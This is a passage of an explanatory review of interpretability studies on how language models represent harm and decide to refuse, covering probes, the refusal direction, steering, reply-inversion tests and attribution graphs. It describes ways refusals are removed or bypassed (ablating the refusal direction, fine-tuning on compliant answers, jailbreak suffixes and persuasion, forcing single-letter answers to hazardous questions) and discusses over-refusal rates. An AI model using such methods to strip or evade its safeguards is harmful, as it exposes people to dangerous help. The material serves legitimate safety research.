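In the toy example, if harm adds to the first number, the two directions would be (3, 4) and (0, 4). Their similarity is 0.8, even though the refusal part is identical. The similarity would be 0.41 if the harm part were perpendicular to the refusal part and 2.2 times as long. One common gate is therefore compatible with the low similarity. It is harder to reconcile with directions that really differ from task to task, which is why the weak results in Qwen and Gemma matter. To separate the harm part from the refusal part, Maskey and colleagues would have needed harmful requests that the model answered, the one combination they didn't use.

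A probe distinguished the two kinds of refusal in the early layers, but the authors warn against reading much into this. The two groups of prompts came from different datasets and used different words, so the probe could succeed before the model had computed anything about harm.

When the team intervened, they found partial sharing between justified refusals and over-refusals. Removing the direction for harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 65 to 20 percent and over-refusals from 55 to 25 percent. Removing a component that produced only justified refusals would not have reduced over-refusals.

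### Reading harm in models that no longer refuse

The confound would disappear in a model that refused nothing, because it would treat harmful and harmless prompts the same way. Llorente-Saguer came close to this by studying twelve small models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3). Each family included a base model without chat training, an ordinary chat model, and a chat model whose weights had been edited to remove the refusal direction.

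For each model, 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples were enough to fit a direction that separated other harmful prompts from harmless ones. The average probability that a random harmful prompt lay further along the direction than a random harmless one was 0.982. The direction also worked on two collections of harmful prompts not used to fit it, and on harmless prompts written to look dangerous. It was less effective as an alarm, catching 80 percent of harmful prompts when the threshold was set so that 1 percent of harmless ones triggered it.

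The signal was still present in the edited variants. The abstract gives the difference from the ordinary chat models as no more than 0.003, but the results for individual models show gaps of up to 0.007, and 0.014 for the plain difference in means. The alarm declined more in one model, Qwen2.5, where the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 83 to 72 percent. These losses are still small if the edit removed the model's refusals, but Llorente-Saguer assumes that it did and doesn't report how often the edited variants refuse.

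If it did work, the direction in those variants can't just be a sign of a coming refusal. That would rule out the simple theory that a model recognises harm only in the sense that it is getting ready to refuse. But it wouldn't show that the model has a shared evaluation, because several unconnected signals, or mere knowledge of the topic, could separate the prompts equally well.

A probe of this kind also may not have detected harm at all. Every AdvBench prompt in the study ended in a full stop, and almost no Alpaca prompt did. A classifier using only the final punctuation scored above 0.99, better than the harm direction. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting anything, but subtler differences between the two collections could remain. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* provides some evidence that probes can detect more than surface differences. On harmful and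 harmless prompts matched for wording, a probe restricted to surface features scored 0.54, close to guessing, while a probe on the activations could still tell them apart.

In Llorente-Saguer's study, the harm direction depended on the method used to find it. The main method takes the highest value that each activation coordinate reaches anywhere in the prompt. The more common method, which other researchers use to find the refusal direction, reads the activation at the last token before the reply. In the four chat models, the two methods gave directions about 73 degrees apart (90 would be perpendicular), yet both sorted prompts with scores above 0.9. Deleting the last-token direction hardly affected the first method's score but lowered the second's by 0.19 to 0.40.

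This might mean that harm and refusal have separate representations. Reblitz-Richardson found something similar in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, where the harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.16. But the angle could also come from the method. The highest values of different coordinates usually come from different tokens, so together they form a vector that may not exist at any point in the computation, in which case no layer could read it. Llorente-Saguer accepts that the measurements don't show whether the two methods found two features or two views of the same one.

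### The same question with four letters to choose from

Another approach keeps the dangerous content and changes the kind of answer the model must give. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, used a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. They made an open-ended version by removing the four options and rewording the question where necessary, then gave both versions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They asked Llama each open-ended question ten times and Qwen eight times.

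Llama refused in about 10 percent of the open-ended runs and Qwen in about 1 percent. In the multiple-choice version, both models almost always gave a letter, even for questions that Llama had refused most of the time. They chose the right letter about as often on those questions as on questions they had never refused. The answers alone show that refusal in these models doesn't depend only on how dangerous the content is.

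Activations might show where the question format has its effect. At layer 11 of Llama, open-ended questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The multiple-choice versions of the same questions scored about 0.035, close to harmless prompts (0.03) and far below plainly harmful ones (0.34). Questions that the model refused more often had higher similarity in the open-ended version, but not in the multiple-choice version. The results for Qwen were in the same direction, but all the values were near zero and the groups were small.

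The reading on the refusal direction therefore seems to fall when the format changes from open-ended to multiple-choice, with two caveats. Cosine similarity measures the angle between an activation and the direction, whereas the projection also depends on the activation's length. The projection would have stayed the same if the multiple-choice activations were about three times as long, which seems unlikely, but the study doesn't report lengths. The content also differs slightly, because the multiple-choice prompts contain four options that the open-ended prompts lack.

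A further experiment did hold the question and the options constant, varying only the instructions. The probability that Llama would begin with "I", the usual first word of its refusals, fell from about 0.5 to about 0.05 when the instructions demanded a single letter. Telling the model that it was facing a multiple-choice question had much less effect. The demand for a bare letter therefore mainly accounts for the drop, but the team reports word probabilities for this comparison, not readings on the refusal direction.

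Both the gate account and the evaluation account can explain the drop. If the format acts on a gate, the model still represents the question as dangerous, but the refusal component stays inactive because the reply has to be a letter. The refusal reading should then fall while the harm reading stays the same. If the format acts on an evaluation, the model represents the question as less dangerous when it resembles an exam. Both readings should then fall, and the model should be less inclined to call the question dangerous.

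Epifantsev and colleagues measured only the refusal direction. They built it from prompts that the model had refused and prompts that it had answered. The refused prompts were probably more harmful on average, so a fall along this direction could reflect a change in the model's judgment of harm or in its tendency to refuse. A harm direction taken at the end of the question could separate the two only if the demand for a letter came before the question, since otherwise the model wouldn't yet have read the demand. The experimenters could also ask "Is this question dangerous?" and offer A for yes and B for no. Forcing the model to pick a letter would stop a refusal from hiding its judgment.

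The researchers prefer a third explanation, in which a fast process for choosing a letter interferes with a slower one that builds up a refusal. To find the layers where each word emerged, they translated the activations at every layer into a guess at the next token. In Llama, the correct letter emerged between layers 15 and 18, while the open-ended refusals built up gradually from layer 11 to layer 25. They then disabled the ten attention heads (separate parts of the attention operation) that most promoted the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

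This is modest support, because probabilities have to add up to one and whatever the letter loses must go to other words. The random heads don't control for that, since they barely affected the letter. The order of events is a bigger problem. The ten heads are in layers 24 to 31, but the refusal reading was already low at layer 11, and later layers can't affect earlier ones at the same stage of the reply. Something must therefore reduce the refusal signal before the letter-choosing heads run, and it could be a change in how the model assesses the question.

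### Information that nothing uses

Even if someone solved all these problems and built a probe that detected harm, and only harm, in every model, the model might still not use that information, as in the Falcon-Mamba example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. Information about harm may well be one of these leftovers. A model trained to predict text has to distinguish a page about poisons from a page about cakes because different words come next, and Llorente-Saguer's base models separated harmful from harmless prompts before any chat training.

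A probe can memorise its examples. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes control tasks, which researchers use to check for this. They give words random labels and see whether the probe learns those equally well. If it does, its success on the real labels means little. Son and colleagues ran a similar check by shuffling their labels. Their probe for refusal in general beat the shuffled version by about 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5, while their probe for the type of refusal beat it by only 0.11.

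A failed probe is no more conclusive, because it may test for the wrong pattern. In the Qwen2.5 models, Llorente-Saguer's ordinary harm directions dropped below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20. A method that measured angles instead of distances along a line stayed above 0.95 in the same layers, so the information was present throughout.

Control tasks can't show whether the model uses what the probe has found. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this for a probe that tells true statements from false ones. It uses a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into features, then removes different groups of features to see which change the model's behaviour. Removing features chosen for both how closely they matched the probe and how active they were changed the behaviour in 17.6 percent of cases, nearly three times as often as removing features chosen for their match alone. Even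 an accurate probe can therefore match mainly features that have little effect on the model's behaviour.

The same could be true of a harm direction, and we could not tell from recordings alone. Elazar and colleagues therefore used a probe only to locate a direction, then ablated it to see how much the model's performance changed (described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*).

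## Steering experiments on refusal and harm judgment

The best-known steering experiment on refusal found a direction that switches refusal on and off, but did not establish what the direction represents. Researchers have since run more experiments to find out.

### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they compared the average activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at many layers and at each formatting token between the request and the reply. Each comparison gave a candidate direction, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best while disturbing the model's other behaviour least.

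Arditi and colleagues found that adding this direction during a run made the models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones. Scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic barely moved after the removal, so general damage doesn't explain why the models stopped refusing. But scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. They suggest that this test comes close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, such as conspiracies and stereotypes.

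"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" uses the term "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, and notes that "the semantic meaning of these directions remains unclear". The direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. The researchers chose it for its effect on refusal, and a harm signal could have that effect too.

In one of their examples, they asked Gemma 7B for three health benefits of yoga while adding the refusal direction. The model declined and explained that yoga can be dangerous because some poses strain the body. It gave a warning as well as a refusal, as expected under the shared-evaluation diagram, so the response looks more like a judgment of harm than the effect of a refusal switch. But a model that has already written "I am unable to" has to finish the sentence somehow, and it may have produced a reason that fitted.

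The word "single" in the paper's title also needs qualifying, because at least in Llama-2, something other than the refusal direction could still prevent most harmful answers. Developers often place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before a conversation. With the refusal direction removed, Llama-2-70B gave harmful answers to only 4 percent of test requests when it had its usual system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, and to 63 percent when it had none. In Qwen-72B the system prompt made almost no difference (78 against 79 percent).

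Other directions can also control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, they found that refusal depends on "concept cones" that contain infinitely many working directions. Any mixture of a cone's basic directions with positive weights also lies in the cone. Wollschläger and colleagues also argue that two perpendicular directions need not be separate mechanisms, because later layers may combine them so that a change along one alters the effect of the other.

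A cone is consistent with both diagrams, because several directions could feed one output gate, or a judgment of harm could itself take up several dimensions. Researchers therefore needed an experiment in which a gate and a judgment would lead to different replies.

### Two positions in the same prompt

Zhao and colleagues first looked at where in the prompt a refusal forms. Llama 3 refused 59 percent of a set of harmful requests when it replied directly after the user's request, and 96 percent when the prompt also included the formatting tokens that normally follow. The gap was smaller in Llama 2 (85 versus 100 percent) and Qwen2 (81 versus 98 percent). Part of the refusal therefore seems to form after the model has processed the whole request, so the team compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token before the reply.

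They used two reference groups in which harm and refusal go together: harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They then took requests in which harm and refusal come apart, and gave each a score:

score = cos(request, mean of refused harmful) − cos(request, mean of answered harmless)

A request with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 would score +0.2, which places it nearer the refused harmful group. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered had positive scores on average, while harmless requests that it refused, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", had negative ones. The requests therefore grouped by harm at that point, whether or not the model refused them. Just before the reply, the signs reversed and the same kinds of request grouped by refusal. The reversal appeared in the early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but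 only in the later layers of Llama 2.

The sources of the prompts could account for some of this. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a collection of safe requests with alarming words, and so did some of the answered requests in the harmless reference group, which may be why they resembled each other. But the source can't be the whole explanation, because the refused requests changed groups between the two positions even though their source was the same.

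The team next computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction just before the reply. They built both mainly by comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, so harm coincided with refusal in both cases, and only the position could distinguish the two directions. In Llama 2 the directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. For comparison, individual requests had an average similarity with the refusal direction of 0.57 when the model refused them and −0.14 when it answered them.

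A low similarity between positions is weak evidence by itself, because a model may encode the same information along different directions at different tokens. Steering with either direction also made models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals in 94 percent of cases at its best layer (layer 9), and the refusal direction did so in 100 percent at its best layer (layer 11).

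In Llama 2 and Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than adding the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a harm signal is sometimes not enough to make a model refuse. If so, uptake of the harm signal is strong in Llama 3 and only partial in the other two models. But the researchers added each direction at its original length, and scaling up the harmfulness direction might have caused more refusals.

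### The reply-inversion test

Raising a model's judgment of harm and triggering its output gate both lead to refusal, so Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the two should lead to opposite answers. They give the model a description of what a user wants, then ask, "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'."

Models usually say something like "Certainly" when they are about to help and "No" when they are about to decline. In this task, however, "Certainly" means the request is harmful and "No" means it is safe. If a user wants to kill the lights in a bedroom, the right answer is "No" because the request is safe.

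The experimenters add the harmfulness direction to the tokens that describe the request. If this makes the model judge the request more harmful, the answer should change from "No" to "Certainly". In a separate test, they add the refusal direction instead. If this makes the model refuse regardless of the request, it pushes the answer towards "No", which should leave it unchanged. They can also subtract each direction, and they can start from a harmful request, for which the unsteered answer is "Certainly". The table compares the two accounts' predictions with Qwen2's answers.

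| Request | Intervention | Expected if it changes the harm judgment | Expected if it changes the type of reply | Qwen2's usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | Certainly | No | No |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal direction | No | Certainly | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | No | Certainly | No |
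| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | No | Certainly | Certainly |

Steering along the harmfulness direction affected the answers as a change of judgment would, whereas steering along the refusal direction acted like a preference for declining or agreeing. In the third row, subtracting the refusal direction tended to make Qwen2 answer that a harmless request could cause harm. If that direction encoded harm, subtracting it should have made the request seem even safer.

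A change in the harm judgment explains both the harmfulness direction's two rows in the table and its effect on ordinary requests, where the same kind of push made models refuse. A preference for agreeable words such as "Certainly" would explain the two rows but not the refusals. For the refusal direction, a preference for declining is enough to explain all the results.

The harmfulness direction therefore changes whether the model refuses and what it says about harm, which are two of the four outputs that distinguish a gate from an evaluation. The test doesn't cover the other two, warnings and judgments of a third party's conduct.

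### Weaknesses of the test, and a partial replication

The comparison between the two directions was uneven. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, so it could affect the answer only through the model's representation of the request. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every token, including the formatting tokens just before the answer, where it could make "No" more likely without changing that representation.

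So the refusal direction may simply favour words like "No". This would still fit the gate reading, since a component that makes negative replies to any question more likely is an output gate. But this possibility weakens the stronger claim that the refusal direction has no influence on the harm judgment. If steering forces the answer to be "No", a small change in the underlying judgment would not be visible in the answer.

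For a more even comparison, the team also computed harmful-minus-harmless directions at several token positions and added each one before the question. In both Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the end of the request changed the most answers. This supports the claim that harm information is clearest at that position, but it doesn't show that directions from later positions push the opposite way.

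The wording of the question is another limitation. In all four versions the team used, "Certainly" meant that the request was harmful. Swapping the meanings of "Certainly" and "No" would show whether the refusal direction is tied to the word "No" or to the verdict that the request is safe. The team also had to adapt the question to each model, because the models sometimes ignored it and responded to the original request.

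Reblitz-Richardson later tried reply inversion on newer models. Steering along a harm direction reversed 33 percent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. But a strong push in any direction can disturb a model enough to change its answers, so a fair test compares the harm direction with random directions of the same length. In that comparison, the harm direction reversed none of Llama's replies and pushed them towards "safe" instead of "harmful". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.

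An earlier attempt in the same project had found no effect because the push was too weak. Results that depend this much on the strength of the push are hard to interpret, and reversing a third of replies is a modest effect. Patching avoids this problem because it copies activations that the model produced. The failure in Llama-3.1 doesn't directly contradict the original result, which came from Llama 3, but it suggests that the finding may not hold for Llama models in general.

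### One harm judgment or several

Zhao and colleagues also found signs that the harm signal is less general than the refusal signal. They computed separate directions for different risk categories. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions.

They then took harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence and tried to make Qwen2 call them safe. Subtracting the harmfulness direction for the same category worked on every request at the best layer, as did subtracting the direction for adult content. The direction for political campaigning worked on 32 percent of requests, and an average over all categories worked on 52 percent. Qwen2 may therefore have several overlapping harm judgments rather than one. It could still have a unified aversion to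 harm, but each of those judgments would have to affect refusals, warnings and verdicts.

The harm signal also worked poorly on text that wasn't a request. The team used the harm score as a detector on a moderation dataset from OpenAI, which includes hateful comments. Depending on the category, it detected 20 to 51 percent of the harmful items with Qwen2 and 25 to 53 percent with Llama 3. With Llama 2 it detected at least 80 percent, but on another dataset it also labelled about two-thirds of safe messages as harmful.

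Adding about 50 examples of the relevant kind raised detection in Qwen2 and Llama 3 to between 83 and 96 percent. The activations evidently contained the information, but the original reference groups, made up of requests, didn't capture it. This matters for the fourth output, judging a third party's act, because if the model represents a dangerous request and a cruel remark differently, steering the first representation might make it refuse more without making it judge other people's acts more harshly.

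### Models that recognise harm and comply

If harm judgment and refusal are separate, a model may answer a dangerous request either because it doesn't recognise the harm or because it recognises the harm but still doesn't refuse. Zhao and colleagues looked for both failures in jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals. They compared machine-generated suffixes, persuasive rewording and ready-made prompt templates.

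The harm score still identified 91 to 100 percent of the successful prompts with suffixes as harmful, depending on the model, but only 42 to 75 percent of those using persuasion. Results for templates were less consistent, with 100 percent identified in both Llama models but only 54 percent in Qwen2. Persuasive wording therefore often seems to affect the harm judgment, while suffixes mostly do not. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that a suffix does reduce the signal along the refusal direction, to about the level of harmless requests, but they tested only one suffix in one small Qwen model.

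Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, seemed to produce a similar separation. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models then began to answer other harmful requests, but their harm scores for those requests hardly changed, even with the largest training set.

Much of the refusal signal survived the training, as did the harm judgment, so the training did not simply disable the gate. The team took the average activation just before the reply for harmful requests that the retrained models now answered, and subtracted the same average for answered harmless requests. Adding the resulting direction to other harmless requests still caused refusals, though the effect weakened slightly with more training examples.

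Since the models answered both groups, the direction can't just be a sign that a refusal is coming. One explanation is that a weakened refusal signal remained but was no longer strong enough to stop a reply. Another is that this position also carries some information about harm, which can still lead to a refusal if an experimenter amplifies it. If the second explanation is right, the two positions separate harm from refusal less cleanly than the grouping experiment suggested.

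### Eleven reasons to refuse

An output gate should work even when the reason for refusing is unrelated to harm. Joad and colleagues tested this by varying the reason for refusing. Six of their eleven categories concern harmful or sensitive content: two general safety sets, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, and professional advice that a model isn't qualified to give. Four others cover requests that a model can't properly fulfil because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability it lacks, or treat it as a person. The eleventh category is meant to represent over-refusal.

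For each category, they compared at least 32 prompts that called for a refusal or something similar with an equal number of ordinary ones. Repeated samples from one category usually gave directions with cosine similarities above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for crimes and hate speech had a similarity of 0.92, while those for crimes and incomplete requests had a similarity of 0.40. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because each comparison picks up the reason for refusing along with the refusal.

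When the team added any of the eleven directions at the strongest setting (a push of 100), Gemma refused at least 98 percent of harmful prompts and at least 88 percent of harmless ones. Refusal rates this close to the 100 percent limit can hide differences between directions. At a push of 60, the safety and over-refusal directions still made Gemma refuse 96 to 100 percent of the harmless prompts, while the four directions for requests it can't fulfil made it refuse only 47 to 71 percent.

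A common component could explain this difference too. The direction for requests with no definite answer has a similarity of 0.72 with one of the safety directions, so a push of 60 along it moves the activation about 43 along the safety direction. Gemma refused 56 percent of harmless prompts after a push of 30 along the safety direction, and 96 percent after a push of 60. A straight line between those two figures gives about 73 percent for a push of 43, and the observed figure for the push along the no-definite-answer direction was 71 percent.

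The same calculation predicts 63 percent for requests that treat the model as a person (66 observed) and 71 percent for those that need an ability it lacks (69 observed). It is less accurate for incomplete requests, predicting 60 percent (47 observed). With the direction for crimes as the reference, some errors reach 12 points. The calculation is crude, but Gemma behaves roughly as if each direction causes refusals only to the extent that it points along a common line.

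The rest of each direction affects how the model refuses. Joad and colleagues asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady while adding different directions. With a general safety direction, it replied that stealing is illegal and immoral. With the direction for incomplete requests, it said it didn't understand and asked for more context. With the direction for missing abilities, it explained it couldn't steal because it had no body.

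No sensible assessment of the request would produce the last of these replies. The experimenters had added a tendency to refuse together with an unsuitable reason, and the model expressed both. The reply about the dangers of yoga may have arisen in the same way, since Arditi and colleagues derived their direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. Adding this direction could therefore have introduced the idea of danger along with the refusal, without the model reassessing yoga.

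Removing directions gave less uniform results than adding them. Without steering, Gemma refused half of the 100 harmful test prompts. Removing the direction for crimes or hate speech ended these refusals, but after the removal of any of the four directions for requests that it can't fulfil, Gemma still refused 34 to 45 percent of the harmful prompts. The paper's table lists eleven removed directions, though the text at one point mentions only a safety direction. If the table is right, any of the directions can cause a refusal, but refusals of harmful requests depend mainly on the safety-related ones.

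Llama-3.1-8B still refused 35 to 64 percent of the harmful prompts whichever direction the team removed. The team suggests that the model has redundant routes to refusal. A difference in method could also explain the result, because Arditi and colleagues had disabled refusal in the closely related Llama-3-8B.

### Why a common control looks like a gate

If one component makes the model refuse both a request for malware and a request to summarise a missing attachment, it probably doesn't represent any particular reason for refusing. It could represent a very general judgment such as "this isn't something to answer". But if it only affects whether the model refuses, it is an output gate, even if we can describe its content as a judgment.

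Joad and colleagues found further signs of such a component with sparse autoencoders. For each of eleven categories, they listed the 1,000 features in Gemma's layer 20 most associated with refusal, and 517 features appeared on every list. Some of the overlap may come from the design, because ten of the eleven comparisons used the same pool of harmless prompts. The team also used GPT-4 to describe the features. Given prompts from all the datasets, GPT-4 associated one feature with missing or external content. Given only prompts about crime, it associated the same feature with malware and the exposure of private information. Such labels are unreliable, but we would expect a gate to have features that respond to both.

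Over-refusal fits this account less well. In an appendix, Joad and colleagues subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts the model answered from the average for harmless prompts it refused, then did the same for harmful prompts. If harm and refusal simply add up, these two estimates of the refusal part should agree, but their cosine similarity was about 0.28. The direction from harmless prompts was somewhat less stable, but probably not by enough to explain such a low similarity.

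The steering results don't resolve this, because the direction labelled "over-refusal" may not represent over-refusal. According to the appendix, it compares unsafe prompts with safe ones, not refused safe prompts with answered safe prompts. The ablation experiment by Maskey and colleagues did suggest partial sharing in Llama. A more direct test would steer along a direction computed only from refused and answered safe prompts. If over-refusal uses the common gate, steering along that direction should also make the model refuse harmful requests it currently answers.

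## Tracing the route from recognising harm to writing a refusal

Steering experiments show that a harm signal and a refusal signal can have different effects, but not how a model gets from one to the other. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) describes a rough three-stage route. The early and middle layers compute whether to refuse. The model then writes the result along the refusal direction, and the later layers produce an apology if that signal is strong. Earlier steering experiments by Arditi and colleagues concentrated on the second stage.

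### From a particular danger to a harmful request

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a whole refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku will advertise either product alone, but it refuses this request because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, a danger the model has to infer from the combination.

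To follow the computation, the team trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that consists of 30 million features, most of them inactive on any given prompt. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the word "I", which begins most of Haiku's refusals. This produces an attribution graph, a map of likely causes, which they simplified by grouping features with related meanings:

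```
mixture is toxic ──┬──► harmful request ──► should refuse ──► "I apologize, but..."
                   │                              │
                   │                              │ suppresses
                   │                              ▼
                   └───────────────────────► warn the user
```

The graph describes the substitute, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also reports three tests of it in Haiku itself, each of which suppressed some of the same features. Suppressing the features for the toxic mixture weakened both the refusal and warning features, and Haiku complied. It added a warning only after its own text had mentioned the two chemicals. When the "harmful request" features were suppressed, Haiku no longer refused at once, but it wrote something closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement. Suppressing the features that identify a conversation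 between a user and an assistant led Haiku to open its reply with a warning.

On this prompt, the knowledge that the mixture is toxic acts as a small shared evaluation, because both refusing and warning depend on it. The "harmful request" features sound more like a judgment, but suppressing them removed the refusal and left the warning, as we would expect if they were part of a gate. However, refusal normally suppresses the warning, so the experiment can't show whether these features would support a warning without a refusal.

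The links between features suggest that the arrangement is more general. Features for assassination, blackmail and criminals, which respond to these subjects in ordinary text as well as in chats, feed a general "harmful request" feature. Further along, the team found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals across 200 varied harmful prompts. These grouped loosely by meaning, so even this later part of the route does not depend on a single feature. However, the method gave the team satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it takes the model's attention patterns as given instead of explaining them.

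Lee and colleagues worked backwards from the refusal signal in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They calculated how the reading on the refusal direction at layer 15 would respond to a tiny change in the activations at layer 5. They then scored each sparse-autoencoder feature at layer 5:

score of a feature = g · d

Here g is the gradient, the change at layer 5 that would raise the refusal reading fastest, and d is the direction the feature adds to the residual stream. A large positive score means strengthening the feature should bring the model closer to refusing.

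The analysis used three harmless requests that Gemma answered but that could sound suspicious. For "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the top features concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination. The most negative scores belonged to features for social gestures, farewells and greetings, which support a friendlier reading. For a question about testing a new bacterium, one of the top features concerned infectious disease, and for a question about getting a client to pay, several concerned fraud.

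Adding these features to the prompt tokens made Gemma refuse and give reasons that matched the feature. In the payment example, the "scam" feature led it to decline to explain how to scam people. When the refusal direction was added instead, Gemma declined to say how to get the client to pay, then remarked that asking for money in exchange for a service is legitimate. It also warned about fraud, but the contrast is still what we would expect if the "scam" feature changed the model's interpretation of the request and the refusal direction mainly changed the reply.

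A commenter on the post objected that a model's decision to refuse seems to come before its written justification, so the stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused the refusal. The objection is fair, and Gemma-2-9B's reply giving its lack of a body as the reason is a good example. The stronger evidence is that the top features raised the refusal reading much more than randomly chosen ones did. But this was a short project with three handwritten prompts, and the choice of layer 5 was arbitrary.

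### Injecting one kind of harm

If signals for particular dangers feed a general harm signal, injecting one of them should raise the general signal downstream. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, using Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 11 categories of harm, they wrote 100 pairs of prompts, matching a harmful request with a harmless one of similar wording and topic, such as a plan for growing illegal cannabis indoors and the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. The difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts, measured at the end of the request, gave one harm direction per category, and a mixed set of pairs gave a general one.

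They then subtracted from each category direction the part that lay along the general direction:

residual = v − (v · ĝ)ĝ

In this formula, v is the category direction and ĝ is the general direction scaled to length 1. Suppose the general direction is (3, 4) and the direction for hate is (5, 5). The shared part is (4.2, 5.6), which leaves a residual of (0.8, −0.6). The residual is perpendicular to the general direction, so adding it can't raise the general harm reading at that layer.

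In later layers, however, the reading usually rose. Most residuals moved the activations closer to the general harm direction than random perpendicular directions of the same length did. Injections in the middle and later layers typically had the largest effects. The models therefore seem to convert information about a specific harm into a more general harm signal, as the links in Haiku also suggest. A direction for the same topic without the harm would have been a stricter control, because a random direction carries no recognisable content and may have little effect for that reason.

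The result supports the point made by Wollschläger and colleagues that perpendicular directions need not be separate mechanisms.

Park and colleagues also used reply inversion, the test in which "Certainly" means that a request could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models, and the ranking of the 11 categories was almost the same in each (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97). When the categories were ranked by how often their residuals caused refusals, the correlations were lower, at 0.59 to 0.80.

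In Qwen, the residual for hate raised the share of harmless requests that the model called harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but made it refuse only 1 percent of them. The residual for illegal activity raised harmful verdicts by only 5.1 points, but made the model refuse 7.1 percent. The team changed more tokens in the refusal test than in the reply-inversion test, so the hate residual's low refusal rate can't be due to changing fewer tokens. Qwen seems to have a judgment about hate that affects its answers to a direct question but has almost no effect on whether it refuses. The judgment might still have made the replies more cautious, but the researchers would have missed this because they counted refusals by looking for set phrases such as "I cannot".

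### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Haiku also apologises when it lacks the information to answer a question. Lindsey and colleagues asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model didn't recognise the name, and they traced the first word of its apology. That word depended on a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. If the model recognises the subject, as it does with Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress these default features and let it reply.

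The interventions mostly fit this account. On the Batkin question, the probability that Haiku would begin with "I" fell from 99.7 percent to 9 percent when the team strengthened the "known answer" features, and "Chess" became the most likely answer, at 51 percent. On the Jordan question, strengthening the "can't answer" features gave "I" a probability of 54 percent, although "Basketball" still had 34 percent. The team had to raise features to as much as 20 times their normal strength, and strengthening the "unknown name" features alone didn't make the model refuse the Jordan question. The graph therefore leaves out a good part of the mechanism.

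Refusals for ignorance and refusals for harm start from opposite defaults. Haiku declines a factual question unless it recognises the subject, but it refuses a request as harmful only if it recognises some sign of danger. When recognition fails, it therefore either declines a question it could have answered or complies with a request it should have refused. False recognition can also cause errors. When the team asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named one he didn't write. Its "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because it knew his name, and suppressing them strongly enough made it decline.

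Different judgments therefore lead to the two kinds of refusal, and one model can make both. This suggests that the similarity Son and colleagues found between safety and knowledge refusals comes from a shared final step. They describe refusal as a "shared commitment" that the model later specifies by type, but in Haiku the specific reason comes first. Both orders could be correct. The model may store the reason at the tokens of the request, commit to refusing at the last token before the reply, and then use attention to retrieve the reason for the explanation. Measurements taken only at the last token would then show the commitment before the reason.

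A further test by Joad and colleagues supports the idea of a common ending with different content. They had a language model classify 25 steered refusals for each direction by type, and the most common type varied between directions.

"Lack of knowledge" may cover several mechanisms. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) separates questions that break a formal rule, such as dividing by zero, from questions that assume something false, on the grounds that different mechanisms are relevant to each. Recognising an unfamiliar name would not help with either kind of question.

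### When a refusal feature changes the answer

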